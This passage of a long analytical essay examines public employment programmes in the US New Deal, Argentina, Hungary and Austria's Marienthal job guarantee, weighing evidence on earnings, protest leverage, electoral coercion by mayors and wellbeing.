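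Aizer, Early and colleagues (2024), in *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program*, traced roughly 25,000 men from Colorado and New Mexico through census, army, Social Security and death records, and compared them by length of service. Each extra year in the Civilian Conservation Corps was associated with 5.2% higher lifetime earnings and about one more year of life. Men who served longer also grew taller, moved to healthier and richer places, and were less likely to claim disability benefits. But soon after leaving, they were no more likely to have a job and their wages were no higher.

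Men who stayed longer might have differed from the others to begin with, so Aizer and colleagues tested for this. They found that men who served longer had not been measurably different before they joined, and that many men had left for arbitrary reasons. Correcting the estimates using a randomised trial of Job Corps, a modern programme modelled on the Corps, barely changed them. That trial took place in the 1990s, so it is an imperfect guide to the 1930s. Together, though, the checks make a real benefit likely.

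The benefits probably came largely from good food, medical care and a chance to move, none of which required the young men to have power over the people running the camps. The higher earnings also depended on decades of strong demand for labour after the war. If the economy no longer needed participants' work, a similar programme might still lengthen their lives without raising their later pay.

### Why the WPA closed

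The WPA ended because employers wanted its workers. As factories geared up for war, its average employment fell from more than three million in the year ending June 1939 to 271,000 in the year ending June 1943. Firms that had refused to hire men over 40 or 45, or young men without experience, began to hire them. In December 1942 Roosevelt ordered the programme closed, saying that private employment had made it unnecessary. He acknowledged that some people still on its rolls might need help from states and cities.

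Many others left for war plants or the armed forces. The craftsmen who had failed to win back the union rate by striking could now get it by changing jobs. Automation would have the opposite effect, because more people would need relief jobs and fewer private employers would want to hire them away.

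## Argentina's programmes: protest movements and party brokers

Unemployed Argentines found a stronger way to pressure a government than the American relief strikers of 1939 did. From 1996, organisations of piqueteros (picketers) blocked roads until officials gave their members places on public works programmes. Some organisations later ran these places themselves. Many piqueteros had already lost their jobs and could not strike, so their history is a rare test of whether people can bargain with a state when employers no longer want their labour.

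### A programme for household heads

Argentina's economy collapsed at the end of 2001. The government had kept the peso equal to the US dollar for a decade. When people lost confidence in that exchange rate, the government restricted bank withdrawals, defaulted on its foreign debt and let the peso fall. Protesters banging pots and pans forced President Fernando de la Rúa to resign in December. The share of people in poverty rose from 37% in October 2001 to 58% a year later, according to Galasso and Ravallion's *Social Protection in a Crisis* (2003).

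In early 2002 Eduardo Duhalde's new Peronist government introduced the Plan Jefes y Jefas de Hogar Desocupados for unemployed heads of household with a child under 18 or a disabled dependant. Participants received 150 pesos a month, about $50 after the devaluation, and had to do 20 hours a week of community work, training, school or subsidised work in a private firm. About two million households had joined by late 2002. *Argentina*, a case study from the Levy Economics Institute, puts the initial cost at less than 1% of GDP.

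The government at first offered the money without requiring work. It added the requirement within months, because officials could not tell who was unemployed in a country where more than half the jobs were informal. There were stories of municipalities enrolling their own staff and civil servants enrolling their wives. The World Bank, which financed about a quarter of the programme in 2002, wanted 90% of participants to work for their payment, and about 80% said they had.

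The plan was not a job guarantee, although officials advertised it as universal for those who qualified. For every nine participants in the October 2002 survey that Galasso and Ravallion used, five applicants were still waiting.

### Who got in, and what changed

Galasso and Ravallion evaluated the programme by comparing participants with waiting applicants of similar age, sex, schooling and family size, using the applicants to estimate how participants would have fared without it. If the families hit hardest got in first, this method would understate the benefit. To check for this, Galasso and Ravallion used a smaller group whom surveyors had also interviewed before the crisis. The estimated gains were similar or somewhat larger, though much less precise.

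| Participants in October 2002 | With the programme | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Working (including programme work) | 86% | 37% |
| Looking for work | 4% | 30% |
| Neither | 10% | 33% |

About half of the people the programme brought into work would otherwise not have been looking for a job, and most of these were women. It therefore lowered national unemployment by about 2.5 percentage points. The government's statisticians had calculated a fall of 5.8 points by assuming that every participant would otherwise have been unemployed. Participants gave up other earnings worth about a third of the payment, which left them about 100 pesos a month better off. The programme hardly changed the overall poverty rate, but it kept about 10% of participants from falling below the income a family needs to buy enough food.

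About a third of participants did not meet even a loose version of the eligibility rules, but half came from the poorest fifth of families, so the plan reached the poor better than most Argentine social spending did. Galasso and Ravallion did not study private wages, so we cannot tell from their work whether the plan, like India's guarantee, helped anyone bargain with an employer.

### How roadblocks won places

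The first big roadblock was in June 1996 in Cutral Có and Plaza Huincul, neighbouring oil towns in Patagonia that had lost jobs when the government privatised the state oil company. Protesters closed a federal highway and demanded food and work. The provincial government ended the protest by handing out places on Trabajar, the main public works programme before Jefes. *The Distributive Politics of Emergency Employment Programs in Argentina (1993-2002)* (Giraudy, 2007) reports that federal and provincial governments afterwards offered places whenever protesters blocked roads.

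Lodola (2003), in *Popular Mobilization and Geographic Distributive Paths*, explains the tactic using the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea that people without power must first create something to bargain with. A laid-off oil worker had no labour to withhold, but a closed highway cost hauliers, shops and factories money every day, and these businesses could be expected to complain to the government.

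If 200 people block a road, giving them all places at 150 pesos a month for six months, the longest a Trabajar job could last, costs 180,000 pesos. A government will pay if it expects to lose more than that, in money or political support, by leaving the road closed or sending in the police. But paying also encourages people in other towns to block roads. Giraudy reports 140 roadblocks in 1997 and 1,609 in 2002, with each day of a blockade counted separately. In July 2001 some 2,000 delegates met and planned a national day of protest, on which more than 40,000 people set up about 145 blockades.

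This leverage came from blocking roads that other people needed to move goods, not from the work that participants did. Like the WPA's workers, they could have stopped work without doing the government much harm. An automated economy would also need roads and ports, so roadblocks could remain effective even after strikes no longer were. That would still depend on how easily the state could clear the roads.

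### Protest, party or need

To test whether roadblocks brought more jobs, the political scientist Lodola compared how much Trabajar money Argentina's 23 provinces and its capital received from 1996 to 2001, allowing for unemployment, population and party control. Until 1999, provinces with more unemployment received more money, and protest made no clear difference. In 2000 and 2001, protest was the best predictor of funding. Each extra roadblock in 2001 was associated with about 40,000 pesos more for the province, enough to pay at least 40 people 150 pesos a month for six months.

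However, this relationship disappeared when Lodola left out Buenos Aires province. Two of the largest piquetero organisations had joined forces there in 2000 and led long blockades, so protest may well have worked there. But the province had previously received only 7.5% of the money while it had about 47% of the country's unemployed, so the government had good reason to give it more anyway.

Giraudy tracked the share of each province's population with a place on any federal employment programme from 1993 to 2002. Provinces with more roadblocks had more places. A typical difference in the number of roadblocks (one standard deviation) went with places for another 0.12% of the population, or 1,200 people in a province of a million. The number of places also rose with unemployment. Provinces with more seats in Congress than their population justified also had more places, perhaps because presidents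 could win votes there cheaply.

Her evidence of party bias is weaker. Peronist presidents gave out more places, but this result changed when she excluded 2002, the year of the crisis. Governors from the rival Radical party and its allies appeared to receive fewer, but that estimate is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Presidential election years made no difference. In *Partisanship and Protest*, Weitz-Shapiro (2006) used a better measure of how governments distributed Trabajar money and found that the usual party criteria mattered under only one administration and that the effect of protest also varied over time.

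Even where party mattered, presidents did not always favour their own side. Lodola found that under De la Rúa, a Radical, provinces with Peronist governors received almost two million pesos a year more than others. De la Rúa needed Peronist votes in the Senate and the governors' agreement to cut spending. Protest probably did win places around 2000 and 2001, at least in Buenos Aires, but need and the ordinary trading of favours between politicians also influenced who got them.

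### Brokers and movement leaders

Comparisons between provinces cannot show who got a place within a town. Party brokers, local activists who hand out benefits in return for political support, often had a say in that. Giraudy collects several reports of abuse. In surveys by a federal oversight agency, people said they had to prove a party connection to get a place. Some governors made participants attend rallies to keep their payments, and in some suburbs brokers took a third of the money. A Jefes participant who lost a third this way, and had also given up other earnings worth a third of the payment, would gain 50 pesos a month instead of 100. These reports establish that the abuse happened, but not how common it was.

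De la Rúa tried to weaken the Peronist brokers by letting registered non-governmental organisations run programme places directly. The piqueteros registered their groups, so members could work their hours in the group's own bakery, brickworks or shoe workshop. The chance of a paid place attracted recruits. The change strengthened organisations that De la Rúa did not control, and piqueteros were among the crowds that drove him from office.

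Some piquetero groups gave places only to people who joined their roadblocks. For someone who needed the money, this was not so different from being ordered to attend a broker's rally, although a roadblock could win more places for the group, while a rally mainly helped the broker's party. Competition between brokers and piqueteros also gave people an alternative. In Buenos Aires province, the Peronist government distributed food through a network of neighbourhood women called manzaneras. In 1997 some of them asked for Trabajar places. Those who got none left the network, and manzaneras played an important part in forming the first organisations of unemployed people.

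### Did the programmes strengthen the movement or buy it off?

Garay (2007), in *Social Policy and Collective Action*, argues that the work programmes helped unemployed people overcome the usual obstacles to organising. Places lasted only a few months, so participants shared an interest in having them renewed. Neighbourhood associations could run projects, which gave them a reason to recruit. Because the government negotiated only after participants had mobilised, participants learned to mobilise again. Moscovich (2012) found that federal spending made protests in the provinces more frequent, particularly when the money bypassed provincial governments.

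By contrast, a later study of 364 national programmes between 2008 and 2019, *Buying stones*, argues that spending at the government's discretion reduced conflict, partly because social movements themselves kept protest under control. Giraudy notes that the Peronists gradually co-opted the piqueteros under President Néstor Kirchner, who took office in 2003. AWID's *Changing Their World* describes groups that by then mainly managed state payments and only occasionally marched together.

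Both accounts can be right. A group with no programme places can gain a lot from a roadblock, while one that already runs thousands risks losing them. The payments were also a sign of the movement's power, because a government has no reason to buy off people who cannot cause trouble. Not every group that took the money became obedient. *Neoliberal Workfare and the Battle for Grassroots Control in Argentina* describes one, FOL, that stayed politically independent and kept winning resources through marches, roadblocks and occupations. The greater danger was that organisations came to rely on state money, which a hostile government could withdraw.

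### Cash, and then work again

As the economy recovered, the government wound Jefes down. It moved many mothers to cash benefits that required no work, and in 2009 it introduced a monthly child allowance for parents who were unemployed or worked informally. Tcherneva, who interviewed participants, criticises steering women back towards cash and reports that the women preferred the jobs. She had helped develop the proposal behind the programme, and women who preferred to stay at home with the money may have been less likely to join. But her finding still counts against the assumption that poor mothers want only the income.

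The social security agency paid the child allowance in cash directly to parents, so brokers and movement leaders could not demand that they attend rallies in return. But parents collected the allowance separately and had no shared workplace, and their organisations had no projects to run.

Work programmes soon returned alongside the allowance. In 2011 activists founded CTEP, a confederation for street vendors, waste pickers and other informal workers that also represented people on work programmes (Bascuas, Felder and colleagues, *Rethinking Working-class Politics*). In 2020 a Peronist government merged several schemes into Potenciar Trabajo, which paid half the minimum wage for part-time work or study and reached more than a million people. Social organisations ran many of its projects. Emilio Pérsico, the official in charge, led one of the largest of these organisations, so the movement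 was now on both sides of the negotiation.

### Milei ends the bargain

Javier Milei became president in December 2023 after promising deep spending cuts. His government ordered police to clear roadblocks and announced that anyone who took part in one would lose their benefits. It also ended the organisations' role as intermediaries, saying this would free recipients from leaders who forced them to march. The complaint had some basis, because some groups had handed out places in ways that left some recipients at risk of losing their payment if they stayed away from a roadblock. But the government's threat to cut benefits meant that recipients still weren't free to decide whether to protest.

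In early 2024 the government split Potenciar Trabajo in two. It moved older people and mothers of large families into a support programme, and most other participants into Volver al Trabajo ("Back to Work"), which was supposed to prepare them for jobs. The payment stayed at 78,000 pesos a month, half the minimum wage of December 2023. Prices more than doubled in 2024 alone, so the payment lost over half its value without any announced cut.

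The government then moved to close Volver al Trabajo. A federal judge ordered it to keep paying, but an appeals court lifted that order in July 2026, Fuego Simondet reported in *La Justicia le habilitó al Gobierno dejar de pagar el plan social* (2026). The ruling let the government stop payments from August, according to La Noticia 1's *La Justicia avaló la eliminación del programa Volver al Trabajo* (2026). Perfil's *La motosierra de Javier Milei puso fin al último plan social* (2026) reported that the replacement was a training scheme with no direct payment, and that the 917,678 recipients would not transfer to it automatically. UTEP, the union that grew out of CTEP, protested that about 900,000 people would lose this income, according to APFDigital's *La Justicia autoriza el cierre del programa "Volver al Trabajo"* (2026).

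In 2001 a few tens of thousands of people blocking roads could win jobs from a weak government. Two decades later, the members of a far larger programme could not protect their payments from a government that was willing to clear the roads and had little to fear from angering the organisations. Recipients also had a weaker legal claim than India's rural workers, who had been able to rely on an act of Parliament, because Argentine governments had set up their programmes by decree and ministerial order. Perfil's *La Justicia habilitó al Gobierno a dar de baja el programa* (2026) reported that the appeals court upheld the executive's power to change and reorganise them.

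## Hungary's public works: jobs as a means of control

Argentina's party brokers had to compete with protest movements for the loyalty of people on work programmes. In many poor Hungarian villages after 2011, the mayor in effect decided who got public work, and people he turned away had little chance of finding another job nearby.

### A duty to work without a right to a job

The programme grew out of a campaign against welfare. In 2008 the mayor of Monok, in northeastern Hungary, demanded powers to punish people who seemed unwilling to work, and his municipality restricted benefits to claimants who signed up for community work. A left-liberal government then expanded public work from about 16,000 people to more than 90,000 and let mayors pick the participants. Viktor Orbán's right-wing Fidesz party won the 2010 election and launched a larger, harsher version in 2011. This history comes from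 *The Consolidation of Authoritarian Rule in Rural Hungary* by Szombati (2021), who did fieldwork in the village where the new scheme began.

At its peak in 2016, the programme employed 223,000 people. *Characteristics of Public Workers* (Szabó, 2022), a study for Hungary's central bank, counted 676,000 people who took part at some point between 2011 and 2019. In the busiest phase, the government spent more than 0.7% of GDP on the programme, about 14 times the average that other rich countries spent on direct job creation. In some districts, more than 15% of working-age people had public works jobs.

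An unskilled public worker earned 78% of the minimum wage in 2011 and only 55% in 2019. People who lost an ordinary job could draw unemployment benefit for only 90 days, half as long as before. From 2013, anyone who refused public work lost the right to jobseeker's allowance. Claimants also had to do at least 30 days of public work or other registered employment a year to keep their benefits, but the state did not guarantee them that work. Szombati points out that even in 2016 there were more poor households than public works places.

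By law, local labour offices decided who got the jobs and mayors only made recommendations, but in practice the offices approved whomever the mayors recommended. Local councils could also shut people out for keeping an untidy house or garden. The scheme failed both parts of the test for a job guarantee, because people who asked for work might not get it and people who declined it lost other support.

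The programme also did not help anyone bargain with a private employer. The public wage was below the legal minimum for private jobs, and from 2015 people who turned down a private job were excluded from public work. The programme is still worth studying because some of its participants were already living without private employers. In 2011, Gyöngyöspata, the village Szombati studied, had about 100 Romani men of working age. Three had jobs, and five more worked fairly regularly for local winemakers. None of the Romani women had work.

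That year the village elected a mayor from Jobbik, a far-right party, after its paramilitary allies had patrolled the streets for 16 days. He enrolled 40 people in the programme, 35 of them Roma, and gave their supervisors video cameras. Based on the footage, a local official expelled three workers for disorderly conduct, so they lost their benefits for three years.

### Asking people about pressure they might be afraid to report

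Mayors could also influence elections by threatening workers with expulsion. The political scientists Isabela Mares and Lauren Young tried to measure this in the April 2014 parliamentary election, which Fidesz won easily. The following month, a survey company interviewed 1,860 people in 93 villages and small towns. Mares and Young chose three fairly poor counties where they expected to find such pressure, so their results do not describe Hungary as a whole.

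People who fear the mayor may not admit it to an interviewer. Mares and Young therefore used list experiments, which estimate how many people share an experience without identifying them. The interviewer read out several statements about the election and asked how many were true, but not which ones. Half the respondents heard three harmless statements, such as that people had voted at different times of day. The other half also heard a fourth, that they had worried about a relative losing public work if they voted the wrong way. If the first group counts 1.05 true statements on average and the second counts 1.11, about 6% of the second group must have counted the fourth.

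The method fails to protect respondents who have to answer "none" or "all", because those answers reveal their response to the sensitive statement. Mares and Young combined statements that most people would accept with one that few would, and tested the lists beforehand. In the groups that heard only harmless statements, nobody counted all three as true and between 2% and 9% counted none.

The survey covered four kinds of pressure: fear of losing public work, fear that a moneylender would demand more, gifts in return for votes, and favours from the mayor's people. Each affected between 5% and 7% of respondents. Judging by the spread of the answers, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. The survey is good evidence that people feared losing public work over their vote, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many did.

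The 5% to 7% share also understates the risk to people in the programme, because only 30% of respondents had a family member receiving welfare, so most had none to lose. People with access to credit, welfare or public work were about 13 percentage points more likely than others to have feared losing a public job.

The fourth statement was about worry, which people can feel without having been threatened. Mares and Young's team also conducted 151 longer interviews, in which villagers said officials had warned that opposition supporters would lose their benefits. The team saw one mayor bypass the official process and interview applicants for public work himself.

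### Why a threat differs from an offer

In *Varieties of Clientelism in Hungarian Elections* (2019), Mares and Young distinguish inducements from coercion by what the voter already expects. If an unemployed woman expects nothing and a mayor promises her a job for her vote, he is making an offer, and she is no worse off if she refuses. If she already has that job and he says he will take it away unless she votes for him, he is making a threat, because refusing would leave her worse off. The threat becomes coercive when she has no reasonable way to live without the job. ScienceBlog's *Study documents electoral corruption in Hungary* quotes Mares calling this the most objectionable form of clientelism, because the voter "has little choice but to comply".

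People also tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, so a threat is likely to have more effect than an equally large bribe. A threat also costs the mayor less, because he has to pay every bribe but carry out a threat only if someone defies him.

Surprisingly, the mayors' own supporters seemed to face more of this pressure. People who felt closer to a party were more likely to have public work and to fear losing it. Those who supported the same party as their mayor, nearly always Fidesz, were about 10 percentage points more likely to report that fear, although this estimate is imprecise. Mares and Young explain this by the secret ballot. About 96% of the voters they asked believed their vote was secret, so a mayor could not easily punish them for voting for another party. But anyone can see who goes to a polling station, so a mayor gains most by giving jobs to people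 who already favour his party and then making sure they turn out. In one place in Heves county, local organisers checked turnout against a list of known Fidesz supporters.

These are correlations, and the survey took place after the election, so some people may have moved closer to Fidesz because they received a job. Mares and Young tried to rule this out by predicting party loyalty from people's views on welfare and minority rights. Using these predictions, the link with fear of losing public work was about as large as before but less certain.

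Threats may also have won votes from people who were not in the programme. In other work that Szombati cites, Mares and Young argue that harsh treatment of claimants appeals to neighbours who think them lazy. Szombati asked roughly 50 non-Romani villagers in Gyöngyöspata about the Jobbik mayor's measures, and most approved. If a guarantee covers only an unpopular minority, the people in it cannot rely on other voters to stop officials from abusing it.

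### Did public work win votes?

Election results are consistent with the survey. In Átlátszó's *A szegények voksa* ("The votes of the poor", 2015), a group of anti-corruption organisations and researchers compared the results with employment data. In 2014, Fidesz and its ally beat their national average by at least 30% in 38% of small settlements overall, but in two thirds of the small settlements with the most public workers. *Votes of the poor*, Political Capital's English summary, warns that the programme created a one-sided dependence on local politicians.

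Jobbik's results make it less convincing that poor villages would have preferred Fidesz anyway, because Jobbik did unusually well in small settlements but worse in those with many public workers. According to Szombati, *A Fidesz-titok* ("The Fidesz secret", Róna, Galgóczi and colleagues, 2020) found a similar link in the 2018 election, when Fidesz did particularly well where there were many public workers and better still where the mayor belonged to the party. However, *Milyen makrotényezőkkel jelezhető előre a magyarországi pártok támogatottsága* (2024), a review of what predicts party support in Hungary, notes that high shares of men, small children and unemployed people were also associated with more Fidesz votes. It criticises journalists for attributing the party's success mainly to villagers and the poor.

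This evidence doesn't show whether people voted out of fear or gratitude, since they may support a government that gave them work because they like having it. The economist Balázs Reizer and his co-authors tried to separate the two motives by comparing areas on either side of a boundary. According to Corvinus University's summary, *Patronized agents*, the programme brought votes to Fidesz nationally and to mayors locally, and the extra support came from the threat of losing public work, not from the programme's popularity. The distribution of programme places between settlements also suited Fidesz's interests.

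### The case for the programme

About two thirds of public workers had been neither working nor looking for work beforehand, so the programme brought many people into the labour force. It also narrowed the employment gap between rich and poor districts, though partly because public workers counted as employed. Private employment also grew in every district.

Many participants valued the work. In 2014 a Romani woman in Gyöngyöspata told Szombati that she could not cook warm food every day for her husband and six children without her wage of about €150 a month. The benefit for people without work was about €70. In some places, families who had lost their benefits regained access to social security through public work. Some mayors let workers take time off to care for relatives or earn money on farms. Szombati cites another researcher who found that Roma in one village preferred depending on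 their mayor to the insecurity of the market.

In Szombati's view, mayors across Hungary gradually moved from punishing public workers to looking after the loyal and useful ones. In Gyöngyöspata, the harassment stopped after Fidesz won the mayor's office in October 2014. The central government had cut local budgets, so villages needed public workers to do jobs that ordinary employees had once done. This gave the workers a little bargaining power. The rules did not allow bonuses, so mayors offered good workers flexible hours and favours instead. But workers had no alternative to the mayor's offer, and the mayor could usually replace them.

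The programme was much less successful at helping people into ordinary jobs. People who did public work in 2012 spent 15% of the following year in other employment, and those who did it in 2018 spent close to 25%. Szabó had no comparison group, so we can't tell how they would have fared without the programme. However, he cites a review of more than 200 studies of employment schemes that found public work the least effective kind. Mayors had a reason to keep their best workers, who might otherwise have had the best chance of leaving for ordinary jobs.

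How long people stayed in the programme depended heavily on where they lived. Half of the participants in Budakeszi, a prosperous district, spent no more than six months in it in total between 2011 and 2019. In Sellye, one of the poorest districts, the median was 2.8 years. As labour shortages grew, the government pushed participants towards private employers, and by January 2019 the programme had shrunk to 119,000 people. Its defenders can reasonably say that it did not trap people when other work was available. If automation reduced the demand for labour, more of the country would resemble Sellye, with people staying in the programme for longer.

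### After the 2026 election

Fidesz lost power to Péter Magyar's Tisza party in 2026, so public workers' dependence on mayors had not made Fidesz unbeatable. But even at its peak, the programme employed only 223,000 people in a country of nearly 10 million. The same pressure could affect a national election far more if most voters depended on public jobs.

The new government has kept the programme. Fidesz had put it under the Interior Ministry, but the inspection plan for 2027 comes from the Ministry of Social and Family Affairs. According to Portfolio's *Bekeményít a kormány a közmunkásoknál* (2026), inspectors will check who uses machines bought with public money, whether recorded stock is in the warehouse, and whether municipalities reinvest their sales income. Inspectors must also count each worker only once towards their targets. In 2025, officials reported checks covering 33,088 people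 but could not show how many of them had been counted more than once. These rules may reduce theft, but checks on machines and stock do not prevent mayors from choosing workers by their politics.

Other plans could affect workers' bargaining power more. Világgazdaság's *Sokaknak okoz fejtörést a vendégmunkásstop, de van, aki már megtalálta a megoldást* (2026) reported in June that the government wanted to replace foreign guest workers with Hungarians who were not yet working, though opinions differed on how many could take those jobs. If private firms hired public workers, mayors would have less to threaten them with. But labour policy did not seem to be a priority. Járdi (2026) reported in *Mindenkit megdöbbentett a Tisza-kormány* that a month after the government took office, it was still unclear whether any state secretary would be responsible for labour policy.

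### Rules that would weaken the threat

Suppose a mayor threatens to drop a public worker from the programme unless she votes for his party. Let *L* be what she would lose if he dropped her, *p* the chance that he finds out she disobeyed and acts on it, and *V* what voting freely is worth to her. The threat works if *pL* is greater than *V*, so lowering *p* or *L*, or raising *V*, would make it less effective.

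The table assumes six months of work at about 49,000 forints a month, the wage Szombati reports, and a benefit of 22,800 forints. It also assumes, for illustration, a risk of 5% if the mayor has to guess how she voted and 90% if he only needs to see whether she voted.

| If the mayor drops the worker | Total loss, forints | Expected loss at 5% risk | Expected loss at 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets no benefit | 294,000 | 14,700 | 264,600 |
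| She gets the benefit | 157,200 | 7,860 | 141,480 |
| She gets the benefit, then her job back after a month | 26,200 | 1,310 | 23,580 |

An enforceable right to a job makes the biggest difference, because a worker who loses her job can get it back. To use that right, she needs a quick appeal to someone the mayor doesn't control, and money to live on while she waits. India's experience with courts and social audits suggests that a legal right alone is not enough.

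Taking away officials' discretion over hiring reduces *p*, because a mayor who knows how someone voted can no longer act on it. A labour office could offer work to everyone eligible or, if places ran short, fill them by lottery. Officials would also have to lose discretion over dismissals and the money each village receives. Otherwise a ruling party could pressure mayors, who would pass it on. In 2011 the head of a regional development body privately told Gyöngyöspata's Jobbik mayor that only people he vouched for would get funds.

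Ordinary employment law would help too. In *State Capacity, Informality, and Clientelism*, Pardelli and Peveri (2025) argue that stricter enforcement of labour rules can weaken the exchange of benefits for votes. Hungary instead excluded public workers from its Labour Code.

A secret ballot protects people only if they trust it, and attempts to buy votes can damage that trust. *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy* describes a survey experiment in Mexico in which people who imagined being offered a bribe were more likely to doubt that their vote was secret. Residents of a few Hungarian villages said that local organisers had gone into polling stations with voters, claiming that the voters needed help with the ballot. Election officials would have to prevent this and stop parties from recording who votes. Even then, ballot secrecy "does not protect against hunger", as UBIE's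 *Dependency is the system* argues in its case for basic income.

People therefore also need an adequate income that no local official can withdraw. If a benefit depended on a mayor's approval, he could threaten to withhold that too. Argentina avoided this by paying its child allowance directly to parents. Hungary's family allowance may double in 2027, according to *Így változik az adózás 2027-ben* (Hóvége, 2026). The increase would make public workers with children less dependent on their mayors but would not help those without children. The government may struggle to go much further because, as *Magyar Péter előtt most nyílik ki az a csapda* (Vermes, 2026) points out, it has far less money to spend than its campaign promises implied.

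## Austria's Marienthal experiment: can a guaranteed job give dignity?

In 2020 the public employment service in Lower Austria began offering guaranteed jobs that people could turn down without penalty, whereas Hungary's public workers risked losing their benefits if they refused a job. It ran the programme in Marienthal, where researchers had documented the effects of mass unemployment 90 years earlier. The programme is a rare test of whether guaranteed work can give people dignity, meaning self-respect and the respect of others, regardless of its effect on their bargaining power.

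### The unemployed of Marienthal

Marienthal, now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl, grew up around a single factory. When the factory closed in the Great Depression, most residents lost their jobs. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied how they coped, and published *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* ("The Unemployed of Marienthal") in 1933. Residents had plenty of free time but borrowed fewer library books and took less part in political and social clubs. The researchers classed people as unbroken, resigned, desperate or apathetic.

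In 1938 Lazarsfeld and a colleague reviewed more than 100 Depression-era studies of unemployment. According to Kasy and Lehner's summary, people without jobs lost confidence, purpose and their sense of time, and became apathetic, not politically radical. If that held generally, people who lost their jobs to machines would be poorly placed to fight for anything else. But the Marienthal researchers had no comparison group, and the residents were also very poor, so it is hard to separate the effects of idleness and poverty. Argentina's laid-off oil workers, who organised roadblocks, show that unemployment doesn't always make people passive.

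Jahoda later argued that a job meets five needs besides income. It structures the day, keeps people active, brings them into contact with others, and gives them a shared purpose and a recognised place in society. Psychologists have since turned her list into a questionnaire, which the evaluators of the new programme used.

### A job that people could refuse

The new programme, MAGMA, ran from October 2020 to March 2024 on a budget of €7.4 million. Kasy and Lehner both helped design the programme and evaluated it, but they published most of their planned analysis before it began. Residents could join once they had been out of work for nine months. They started with about eight weeks of training and counselling, and risked losing benefits if they didn't attend. After that, they could decline a job and keep their unemployment benefit, but nobody who received an offer declined it.

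Over the whole programme, 112 people were eligible and 80 found work. A new social enterprise employed 45 of them, 22 took subsidised jobs with other employers, and 13 found jobs without a subsidy. Some of the rest couldn't work because of illness or for other reasons. The employment service paid all the labour costs of the subsidised jobs for three months and 66% for the next nine. Everyone earned at least the minimum wage that unions and employers had agreed for their occupation. In 2020 that minimum was around €1,500 a month, less than half the local average of €3,308, so few people with ordinary jobs would have wanted to switch to one in the programme.

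Staff tried to fit the work to the person. They offered part-time hours to people with other obligations and lighter tasks to those in poor health, and participants could propose their own projects. The social enterprise did carpentry, tailoring, gardening and renovation. Werner V., a 60-year-old with several degrees, had sent more than 600 job applications in three years. He took a job documenting Marienthal's history with the local museum. Michaela P., a former canteen worker, started an office internship at a funeral parlour. Her employer noticed that she could paint and gave her a permanent job that includes decorating urns.

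### What changed in the first months

Kasy and Lehner matched the 62 people eligible at the start into 31 pairs with similar ages, education, health and work histories. Within each pair, they randomly chose who would go first. The early group was due to start work in December 2020 and the other group in April 2021. Surveyors questioned both groups in February 2021, between the two start dates.

The table gives the main results. Apart from income, each measure runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The 95% ranges are again calculated from the published standard errors.

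| | Waiting group | Early group | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income, euros | 888 | 1,280 | +392 | +110 to +674 |
| Economic security | 0.44 | 0.59 | +0.15 | +0.04 to +0.26 |
| Wellbeing | 0.58 | 0.73 | +0.15 | 0.00 to +0.30 |
| Benefits of work, overall | 0.57 | 0.68 | +0.11 | +0.03 to +0.19 |
| – Recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | +0.14 | −0.02 to +0.29 |
| – Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | +0.11 | 0.00 to +0.22 |
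| – Social contact | 0.57 | 0.65 | +0.09 | −0.05 to +0.22 |
| – Shared purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | +0.06 | −0.06 to +0.19 |
| – Time structure | 0.67 | 0.72 | +0.05 | −0.07 to +0.17 |
| Social inclusion | 0.52 | 0.76 | +0.24 | −0.15 to +0.63 |
| Social status | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.01 | −0.11 to +0.09 |
| Physical health | 0.76 | 0.83 | +0.07 | −0.03 to +0.18 |
| Economic preferences | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 | −0.06 to +0.06 |

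The early group was clearly better off financially and had a higher overall score for the benefits of work. That score includes financial strain, which improved more than any of Jahoda's five benefits. The results for those five are much less certain because only 43 people answered these questions. Kasy and Lehner list time structure and shared purpose among the programme's large gains, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

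The social inclusion score combines how many new people someone had met in the past month with whether they were in a relationship. The early group reported meeting about nine new people and the waiting group about four. This difference is to be expected, since the early group had just gained colleagues. Relationship status did not change.

Kasy and Lehner had not expected a few months of work to affect physical health or economic preferences, such as patience, trust and willingness to take risks. They found no clear effect on either, which made them more confident that people weren't just telling the surveyors what they wanted to hear. Symptoms of anxiety and depression also did not clearly improve.

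### Later results and the cost

Once both groups had started work, Kasy and Lehner compared them with long-term unemployed people they surveyed in three similar towns. In February 2022, participants still scored 0.13 higher on the overall benefits of work, and by then also 0.13 higher on social status. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiment, because only 30% of those contacted in the other towns responded to the survey, compared with 77% in Gramatneusiedl.

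Some of the rise in status came before people started work. In February 2021, people still waiting for their jobs already rated their status about 0.12 higher than people in the other towns did. One of the three status questions asked what people expected in future, so the promise of a job may have been enough to raise the score. The last survey took place two years before the programme closed, so it doesn't show whether people kept any of these gains after their jobs ended.

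According to official employment records, participants were employed for an average of 771 days over the full three and a half years, compared with 216 for similar people elsewhere. Subsidised jobs accounted for 518 of the 555 extra days. Kasy and Lehner also combined data from similar towns into an artificial comparison town, weighted to match Gramatneusiedl's unemployment over the previous decade. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points to below 1% of working-age residents, a larger fall than in any of the 25 towns they checked. Total unemployment fell by about one point, but roughly three in ten of those towns did at least as well, so that result could be due to chance.

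Early reports suggested that the programme would pay for itself. INET Oxford's *Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing & Eliminates Long-Term Unemployment* (2023) forecast a cost of €29,841 per participant per year, compared with about €30,000 for a year of unemployment benefits. But Kasy and Lehner's latest estimate, in the version of their paper accepted in February 2026, is that the programme cost €237 per participant per month, or about €2,800 a year, after subtracting the benefits the state no longer had to pay. Participants' incomes rose by only €102 a month. This was an expensive way to give people money, so the case for the programme depends on what the work itself was worth to them and to the town.

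### Jobs for unemployed people over 50

Most Marienthal participants did not move into ordinary jobs during the programme. A larger Austrian scheme, which offered long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over up to two years of fully subsidised work, was much more successful at moving people into such jobs. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2025) compared people on either side of the age limit, who should otherwise have been similar. It found that taking part raised the share in regular, unsubsidised employment by 43 percentage points two years after the scheme ended.

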